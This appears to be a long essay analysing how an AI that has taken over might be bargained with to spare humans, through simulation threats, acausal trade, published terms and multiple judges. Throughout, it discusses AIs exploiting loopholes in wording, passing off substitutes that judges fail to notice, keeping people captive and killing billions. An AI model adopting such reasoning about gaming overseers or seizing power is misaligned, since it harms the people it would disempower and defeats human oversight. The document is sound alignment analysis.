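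Diamonds were already a standard example. Yudkowsky (2015) asks in *Diamond maximizer* how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, even with unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because the amount of it can be defined briefly, as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If even this goal is hard to give an AI, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle. The definition also shows how easy it is to get written terms wrong. In a comment, a reader quoted it as asking for three neighbours and pointed out that it should be four. Carbon atoms with three neighbours form graphite, so an AI that followed that wording would have made graphite instead of diamond.

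A definition without mistakes can still fail when the AI learns more about the world. A companion article, *ontology identification*, describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their AI represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, and its goal is to have as many of these as possible joined to exactly four others. Experiments then show that atoms have nuclei. A person would decide that carbon had always been nuclei with six protons and carry on, but the AI has no rule for doing this. If it could believe only in worlds made of indivisible atoms, it would conclude that an enormous computer made of such atoms was simulating nuclear physics, and it would try to make diamonds outside the simulation.

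Learning what things are made of also raises new questions. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original definition didn't specify whether it counts. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people know that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to value a creature with only some of them. The dispute over whether an upload is human is similar, and neither of the two demands settles it.

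The AI could ask its makers whenever it was unsure, but it would have to know who they were. If it thought of them as things built from carbon atoms, it might fail to recognise them once it described the world in terms of quantum fields.

Soares sees the same difficulty in teaching an AI by example. Suppose people show it many outcomes labelled good or bad. A cleverer version of the AI later reviews the labels and finds bad outcomes that people had labelled good because they looked good. It concludes that people were asking for whatever looks good to them. A steered title would fit that description very well, because it would look good to its owners. People could ask instead for what they would endorse after careful thought, but the AI would still have to pick out that idea from many similar ones.

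He thinks this may be possible, but that anyone who could do it would have no need to bargain. They could build an AI that wanted paperclips and keep it switched off unless it wrote the code for a better one. The new AI would have to spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity would want if it were wiser, and people would check that it would do so. If the first AI refused, they could try another.

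This is convincing when the judges are people who have to check an AI's intentions before they release it. It matters less when the judge is a superintelligence that can read the AI's code and tell what it means by "human". Soares's AI also has no particular reason to guess well what people had in mind. It would try much harder if a judge would reward it for giving them that.

### Guessing what the judge wants

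In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi argues that nobody has to solve Soares's problem. During training, AIs already learn to predict which answers people will rate highly. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation has to make a similar prediction about whoever is running it. This is harder because the AI has never dealt with them, but it can make reasonable inferences about what they want. Matolcsi expects it to get some details wrong.

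He also makes the prediction easier by asking for less. He agrees with Soares that an ideal future may be too ill-defined to request, so he mainly asks the AI to leave people alone, so that the next generation can grow up, have children and work on improving the Earth. The philosopher Will MacAskill similarly argues, in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, that people know too little about the best possible future to aim for a specific utopia.

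If Matolcsi is right, loopholes help the AI only when its judge has to go by the wording. Turchin makes the related point, about his own message to future AIs, that an AI humans no longer control has no reason to exploit the wording of what they wrote and will just take any useful information from it. For example, if someone offers it ten paperclips for a favour, it learns that the person has ten paperclips.

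An AI that has to guess what the judge requires may even do more than is required, as long as the extra takes few resources. Suppose the judge offers a reward worth ten billionths of everything, and the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that boiling the oceans would lose it the reward. Boiling them would then lose the AI half a billionth of everything on average, so it will leave them alone if that means giving up less than half a billionth.

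The same doubt has hardly any effect on the second demand. Suppose the AI could hand over two billion dwarf galaxies containing 1% of all resources instead of typical ones containing 10%, and again thinks there is a 5% chance that doing so would lose it the reward. Offering the dwarf galaxies saves it 9% of all resources, so it would choose the typical ones only if the reward were worth more than 1.8 times all the resources it has.

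Matolcsi's modest request does not extend to other galaxies. People can live freely on Earth if the AI mostly leaves them alone, but they can't reach other galaxies without its help. It would have to supply ships, machines and probably a great deal of advice, all of which would give it opportunities to steer them. Matolcsi asks for much more from an AI that only wants to survive, which would have to create a successor that shares human values. He admits that he has no clear answer to what sharing human values means, but he expects humanity's successful descendants to have one and the AI to predict it. That would be much harder than predicting that people would like to be left alone.

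The comparison with training is also too optimistic in some ways. An AI in training makes many attempts and learns from its mistakes, whereas here it has one attempt and gets no feedback from the judge until it has committed itself. Training can also reward an AI that has learned the wrong goal, like the one Højmark and colleagues describe, which learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An AI clever enough to take over the world would surely understand what its judge wanted, but it would also know which substitutes the judge would fail to notice, and it would have no reason to prefer the real thing. It would have little chance of passing off a substitute to simulators who can read its mind, but a much better one with an alien tourist.

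### Leaving benevolence undefined

Turchin thinks it is safer not to define benevolence, since nearly every definition so far has been flawed. Defining it as maximising smiles is an obvious failure, but he also objects to coherent extrapolated volition because it assumes that human values need extrapolating, that they can be combined into one set, and that an AI may do this against people's present wishes. He also objects that it leaves out the values of animals and aliens.

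Any such definition depends on who counts as human, and Turchin argues that settling this would settle most of what human values are. The answer has also changed, he says, from only rich men in ancient times to everyone and even some animals today. If the ancients had published terms for a future AI, those terms might not cover most people now alive.

He also doesn't want to leave the definition to a panel of judges, whether a human jury, aliens, God or the owners of a simulation. Each could introduce hidden biases, rule out good possibilities or encourage what he calls "lawering", the manipulation of rules. He would rather let a superintelligence work out benevolence for itself. He accepts that this is risky, but thinks human definitions may be riskier. People could still help by writing better utopias. Most existing ones are boring or repressive, which he takes as a sign that people don't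 know what they want.

This is good advice for an AI that wants to be benevolent and might do harm by following a bad definition. An AI that only wants a reward would use the freedom to look for the least it could do for humans that its judge would still call benevolent, rather than to think more deeply about benevolence. An undemanding judge would have no published terms indicating that humans wanted anything better.

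Turchin offers some hints for an AI that cannot imagine true benevolence. Besides the conditions described earlier, such as freedom and a ban on rewriting minds, he asks it to cure ageing and disease, preserve human civilisation, and consider whether other superintelligences would find the result acceptable. He describes the minimum as the present world without its worst features.

Read literally, one of Turchin's hints would allow the AI to imprison everyone. He grants people freedom only where it doesn't conflict with preventing death, illness, extinction and unbearable suffering, and keeping people in padded rooms would prevent most accidents. His other hints weigh against this, because they describe a world that most people now alive would agree is good and that resembles the present one with a few improvements. An AI trying to understand what he meant would leave people free, but one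 looking for an excuse to imprison them would quote the first hint and ignore the others.

However the hints are interpreted, the AI could follow all of them without giving humans a tenth of the galaxies. A slightly improved version of the present world fits on one planet, and the AI could keep everything else.

### Rules and standards

People could add terms to close the gaps one by one, but each term would exclude only a token that somebody has already thought of. A longer version of the first demand might require that everyone alive on a certain date keep their bodies, that nobody alter them without their consent, that the planet stay habitable, and that all this last a billion years. Even Greenblatt's careful definition of death would let an AI keep people as healthy prisoners, and a superintelligence looking for gaps would presumably find stranger gaps than that.

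Making the terms mathematically exact would not remove the problem. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the suggestion that a theorem prover could guarantee an AI will behave well. They say that no known theorem would both be provable about an AI in an unpredictable environment and mean that the AI was good for everyone.

Detailed terms do have the advantage that a weak judge can apply them. A visitor who understands nothing about humans can check that the Earth still has oceans and count its people, just as a court can enforce the parts of a contract it can verify. Exact terms also make it harder for a judge to withhold a reward by claiming the AI fell short in some vague way.

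The alternative is a general standard, such as requiring the AI to do what the people affected would accept if they knew all the facts. This covers even tokens that nobody thought to list in advance. But it needs a judge who can work out what people would accept, including people who have died by the time the question comes up.

The standard also leaves the judge several things to decide. The judge should consult people as they were before the takeover, since an AI could alter them until they accepted anything. It should compare their treatment with the free Earth the AI could have left them, because people who expect to die will gladly accept imprisonment. It must also decide how many people have to agree. If a majority is enough, as Turchin's hint implies, the AI could sacrifice almost four billion people to please the rest.

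The standard is less useful for the second demand, because few people have any idea what they would do with two billion galaxies. If the AI offered them 2,000 and truthfully explained how many descendants these could support, many well-informed people might accept, and the AI would keep 99.9999% of the share it owed them. The terms for a large share therefore need to state an exact number and a rule for choosing the galaxies. For example, the AI could divide all the galaxies into ten parts and let the humans pick one. This would protect them from getting only dwarf galaxies, provided they could judge the parts without relying on the AI's advice. A general standard would then have to establish whether they really controlled the part they had chosen.

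Rolf Nelson once suggested making a promise without stating any terms. If humans succeeded in building a friendly AI, he would ask it in 2050 which promise, made in 2007, would have been most effective at making a rogue AI friendly. He would then act as if he had made that promise. The rogue AI would have no wording to exploit, but it would have to work out what the promise was, and it would get no credit for an honest mistake.

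### Who would use the terms?

Published terms are most likely to change a judge's standard if the judge is a simulator descended from the people who wrote them. These simulators could have read the terms and even promised to apply them, although it is unclear how much that promise would be worth. One commenter under Matolcsi's proposal thinks people should promise only to consider the scheme carefully later. Matolcsi fears that he would then talk himself out of going through with it, so he suggests a firmer promise to go ahead unless serious new drawbacks appear or the trade-off looks very different than it did in 2024. Another commenter says that a young AI would not know whether people would keep their word, but would still find the deal worthwhile if it thought there was a 50% chance they would.

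Simulators who keep their word may apply outdated standards. Matolcsi, for example, would have them defer to the opinions of 2024. Over a billion years, the people on Earth may come to want freedoms that nobody in 2024 had thought of, and the AI would have little reason to provide them. Simulators with other interests, such as an AI testing its successors, would have no reason to consult the terms humans had stated.

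In acausal trade, it matters when the partner's history separated from ours. Survivors in a branch that split off after the terms were published would have the same text and could adopt it as their standard. Survivors in branches that split off earlier would never have seen it. They might have written something similar, in which case our text would help the AI guess what they wanted but would not have influenced it. Distant aliens will never read our text either, and would need to predict it only if they wanted humans to have whatever humans had asked for.

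Rival AIs on Earth could read the terms and use them to judge the victor. Visitors who came later could do so only if the victor kept an honest copy, or if they had picked up a broadcast sent before the takeover. If the victor had accepted the terms, observers could check its conduct against them to see whether it had broken its word, but they might overlook mistreatment the terms didn't mention. If the victor had never accepted the terms, breaking them could damage only its reputation for how it treats the powerless.

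If an AI spares humans out of kindness, the AI itself judges what counts as fulfilment, and stating the terms in advance could change its standard only by influencing its values as they form. Turchin hopes that AIs will read his message early in their development. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such lessons would survive in the intended form. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for foods that helped them survive and have children, but people later invented ice cream. They expect that an AI trained to keep deals would likewise end up wanting something strange and unhelpful. They also point out that most adults don't feel bound by what they promised when they were four. Once the AI's values had settled, published terms would matter only if it already cared what people wanted, in which case they could prevent some honest mistakes. They would make no difference to an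 AI that wanted praise.

Terms that only inform the AI's guess about what its judge will require can also lower that guess. Another open letter to a future AI, *epistle to the successor*, asks it to spare the Earth's biosphere, then makes a lesser request in case it is determined not to. Turchin does the same when he asks an AI that must kill people to do it reversibly, and so does Matolcsi when he offers two planets for uploads. These fallbacks might save somebody if the main request fails. But an AI that is unsure how strict its judge will be can also learn from them that people like its judge might settle for less.

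## Do several reasons together demand more than each alone?

An AI could have several weak reasons at once to spare humans. It might care about people slightly, suspect that it is in a simulation and hope to trade with aliens. Greenblatt pools these reasons in his notes for Redwood Research, and guesses that an AI that takes over has perhaps an 85% chance of having at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or racing against rivals. That leaves a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

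He then gives a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. After accounting for people an AI might kill to win power or because it wanted them dead, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction if AIs take over. On average, he expects about half of the people now alive to die.

These are guesses about survival. A healthy prisoner counts as a survivor, so the numbers don't indicate how the survivors would live.

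The reader of Greenblatt's notes who predicted simulated people praising the AI puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at 10% to 15% at most. That includes the 1% for kindness, 1% for trade with humans in luckier branches, and 5% to 10% for acausal and ordinary trade with aliens combined. On these estimates, a takeover would usually cause extinction.

Another critic, writing in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over, and thinks the death toll would probably be either very low or close to total. The critic argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. To kill billions and spare the rest, the AI would need to care enough to disarm humanity without killing everyone, but too little to mind billions of accidental deaths. The critic compares this to fatal airliner accidents, of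 which roughly half kill everyone on board and few kill about half of those aboard.

The critic groups keeping a few people in a zoo with extinction, whereas in Greenblatt's figures the zoo would count as survival. Whether an outcome is good therefore depends largely on what the AI's reasons require beyond survival.

### Who pays for freedom?

Suppose that storing brain scans costs an AI 1 unit of resources, keeping living captives costs 10 more, and leaving the Earth free costs another 1,000. Three judges offer rewards:

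- A collector pays 500 for scans or anything better.
- A conservationist pays 300 for living humans, captive or free.
- A human civilisation in another branch pays 400, but only for a free Earth.

These amounts already allow for the AI's doubts about whether each judge exists and will pay.

| What the AI does | Total reward | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores scans | 500 | 1 | 499 |
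| Keeps captives | 800 | 11 | 789 |
| Leaves the Earth free | 1,200 | 1,011 | 189 |

The rewards for a free Earth exceed its total cost, but the AI still keeps people captive because that leaves it 600 better off. Freeing them would cost another 1,000 and earn only another 400, from the human civilisation, since the other two judges give their full reward either way. As with a single judge, the extra reward has to exceed the extra cost.

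The same 1,200 would be enough if all three judges rewarded only a free Earth. The AI would then gain nothing from keeping captives and 189 from leaving Earth free. But the outcome could be worse if only one judge became stricter. If the conservationist alone joined the human civilisation in insisting on freedom, the AI would gain 489 from keeping captives and 499 from storing scans, so it would store scans and keep nobody alive.

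Several reasons that are each too weak to make an AI leave humans free can be enough together if they all favour the same outcome. If three civilisations each paid 400 for a free Earth, their payments would together cover the extra 1,000 that freedom costs. An AI's own slight preference for humans being free would also count towards the total.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes suspects that anyone willing to pay extra for living people instead of stored ones would probably also care how well those people live. If so, the conservationist in the example is unusual. But the conservationist would have to offer over 600 more for free people than for captives to change the AI's choice, so a mild preference for people's comfort would not be enough.

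*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that giving humans good lives would take very few resources beyond those needed to keep them alive. A superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to mistreat people the way farmers confine animals to produce meat. Once it had set aside some matter for humanity, it could provide excellent conditions using a small fraction of that matter. Humans would lack only a larger share of the universe, and the AI would have to give up something it valued to provide that.

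This makes miserable captivity less likely, but the AI may provide only comfortable captivity. Leaving people on a free Earth also delays the AI's industry, while keeping them in a pleasant shelter or virtual world largely avoids that delay. One reply to the essay warns that humans "don't get to choose what existence means". The essay's author accepts that the option requiring the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone and rebuild them later. An AI willing to devote even fewer resources could restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be the first generation of humans. That would preserve a future for humanity, as the author defines it, but kill everyone now alive.

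### Offers that nobody makes

The example follows the structure of the model of bribes and competitive bids in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986). In that model, several bidders each offer one decision-maker a list of payments for different actions. The decision-maker takes the action with the highest total payment after subtracting the action's cost to it.

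Bidders can miss an outcome that would suit them better. Two people bid for an object that divides into two pieces, and they prefer different pieces. Each values their preferred piece at 6 and the other piece at 5. One values the whole at 8, and the other values it at 7. Giving each person their preferred piece would produce a total value of 12. But if each expects the other to bid only for the whole, neither gains by bidding for a piece. The person who values the whole at 8 then buys it for 7, and the total value is only 8.

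Judges who want humans to be free could fail in the same way. Suppose two civilisations each value the step from captivity to freedom at 600, and the AI wants just over 1,000 for it. Together they could offer enough, but a civilisation that expects the other to offer nothing has no reason to make an offer, since its own would be too small. Acausal traders might avoid this if they can predict both each other and the AI.

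The bidders can also reach a better result. Bernheim and Whinston prove that if every bidder's offers reflect how much more it values one outcome than another, the decision-maker chooses the action with the greatest combined benefit to the bidders and itself. But humans would not be among the bidders after a takeover, so this total would not include benefits or harms to them. If the offers in the first example match what the three judges value, captivity has the greatest combined benefit, however much the captives hate it.

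Another difficulty arises when bidders don't know the decision-maker's costs. Martimort and Stole (2024) show in *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* that each bidder then offers less to avoid overpaying and ignores the effect on the others, so together they distort the outcome more than they would if they cooperated. A judge could easily be unsure how much an AI minds a month's delay. If a free Earth requires offers totalling 1,000, four civilisations that would each pay up to 300 could secure it. But if each offers only 240 in the hope of a bargain, the total is 960 and people remain captive.

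### Judges who want different things

Every judge considered so far would be content with a free Earth, even if some would accept less. Suppose instead that one civilisation rewards the AI for leaving humans alone and another rewards it for improving them. The AI cannot earn both rewards for its treatment of the same people unless both judges accept the improvements.

The civilisation that wants improvement may have the advantage. If the AI can satisfy it with altered uploads that use 11 units, while a free Earth requires 1,011, the other civilisation must outbid it by more than 1,000 units to protect people. The AI could also earn both rewards by leaving the originals free and building improved copies elsewhere. That works only if the improvers accept copies and whoever is protecting the originals does not object to the copying.

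A compromise may get no reward from either side. Martimort and Stole describe two lobbyists who want a politician to move in opposite directions. In one possible equilibrium, neither pays for any policy in the middle, so moderate politicians choose a policy at one edge of that middle range. An AI that faced similar offers might leave people entirely alone or remake them completely, and never consider a compromise such as a free society with a cure for ageing.

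A single judge can settle the conflict by deciding which demand comes first. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi puts freedom first and rewards improvements only if the AI grants that freedom. He also thinks the AI is quite unlikely to find many other kinds of simulator as plausible as humanity's successors. If he is right, the AI can mostly ignore the others. But aliens who arrive later may want something else, and they can prove to the AI that they exist.

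A judge might even want humans harmed. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says that somebody could pay the AI to carry out a threat against humans, which would probably leave them worse off than if they had died. He considers such motives unlikely, but the threat would be aimed at whoever cares about humans, so it could become more valuable as more judges offered to pay for human safety.

### Doubts that several judges share

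Having several reasons raises the chance that at least one works, but by less if they tend to fail together. In the discussion under his notes, Greenblatt says kindness and trade are each more likely than not. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his combined figure of 85%. If the two always occurred together, the chance would still be 60%.

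Some of the reasons can fail together, so they are not independent chances of rescue. If humans almost never succeed at building an AI that shares their values, there are few survivors to make acausal trades and few descendants to run simulations. If there are no aliens, the AI has nobody to sell scans to and may have no reputation to protect.

Other failures would defeat every reason at once. An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month for a reward, whether it came from a simulator or from the AI's own kindness. The critic who expects nearly everyone to die also doubts that an AI defying its makers would be fully rational, because current models that defy people often seem to be hallucinating or acting out a malicious character. If an AI wasn't weighing rewards, adding more judges would have little effect on it.

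Doubts that apply to several reasons at once do not always weaken the AI's own motive. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that one judge will give it 100 units of resources, and a 10% chance that another will give it 100. Its expected gain is 20 units however the two chances are related. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity cares only about that expected gain. The connection between the judges matters more to people forecasting whether the AI will find any of the reasons convincing.

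Reasons can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Greenblatt describes simulations as a way to trade with AIs whose decision theory is too naive for acausal trade, so a simulation might influence an AI that would ignore a distant partner. Habdank's *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes combining three reasons. AIs would learn a worldview in which someone runs our universe as a simulation because human lives produce useful training data. In this worldview, humanity is the purpose of the world, the AI would cease to exist if humanity stopped being useful, and the simulator sees everything the AI does.

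Habdank argues that an AI obeys an observer only while it believes the observer exists. A purpose alone is a rule that the AI can set aside, and an AI with only a stake in humanity's survival might bet that nobody would notice a single betrayal. The proposal also gives the AI a reason to leave people free, because if it coerced them or made their lives uniform, the data would lose its value and the simulator might end the world.

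This combination would demand much more than stored scans or a zoo, but it is an untested hypothesis. All three reasons also depend on the same story, so an AI that stopped believing it would lose them all. Habdank proposes experiments to test whether the three work better in combination, and accepts that the most misaligned systems may be the least receptive.

### Reasons that run out

Even independent reasons may not protect people at the same time, because each can lapse in its own way. For example, an AI may at first spare people because it needs human allies, who Greenblatt suggests could be useful for a transitional period.

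| Reason | What could end it |
|---|---|
| Need for human allies | The AI becomes able to manage without them |
| Simulation | The AI becomes confident that its world is real |
| Acausal trade | The AI learns that few partners exist or that they won't pay |
| Reputation | The AI expects to meet nobody else whose opinion matters |
| Kindness | The AI's values change, or it finds something it prefers to existing people |

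An acausal trading partner that predicts the AI's whole future can withhold its side of the trade if the AI plans to betray humans later. Of the AI's reasons for sparing humans, kindness might last longest. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs able to prevent unintended changes in their own values would keep a slight concern for humanity indefinitely.

A later reason for sparing humans can be much weaker than the one it replaces, because most of what the AI gives up by leaving the Earth free comes from the initial delay. Suppose that the AI loses 990 of the 1,000 units in the first year, and accepts this delay because a simulator offers it 1,100. By the time it is sure that its world is real, it can gain only 10 units by taking the Earth. A reputation worth 20 units is then enough to protect people, though it would have been too small to justify the original delay.

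If there is a gap between the reasons, people are safe only if the AI has already bound itself. Matolcsi's scheme requires the AI to do so while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that early AIs might put off building superintelligence for decades because they would not know how to make it share their values. The delay would give them longer to make a binding commitment while still uncertain, but they would also lack overwhelming power over humans throughout it, which could lead to conflict, according to the essay.

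A commitment also fixes whatever the AI's reasons required when it made the commitment. If they required only that humans stay alive, the AI might commit to keeping a small population safe in a shelter, and then be unable to release them when a later judge offered to reward it for freeing them. A commitment to leave people free would protect them if someone later offered the AI a reward for altering them. If the AI committed to a minimum standard instead of an exact form of treatment, other judges could still reward it for doing more. But if it had already scanned everyone and destroyed the Earth, no later offer could get it to leave humans a free Earth.
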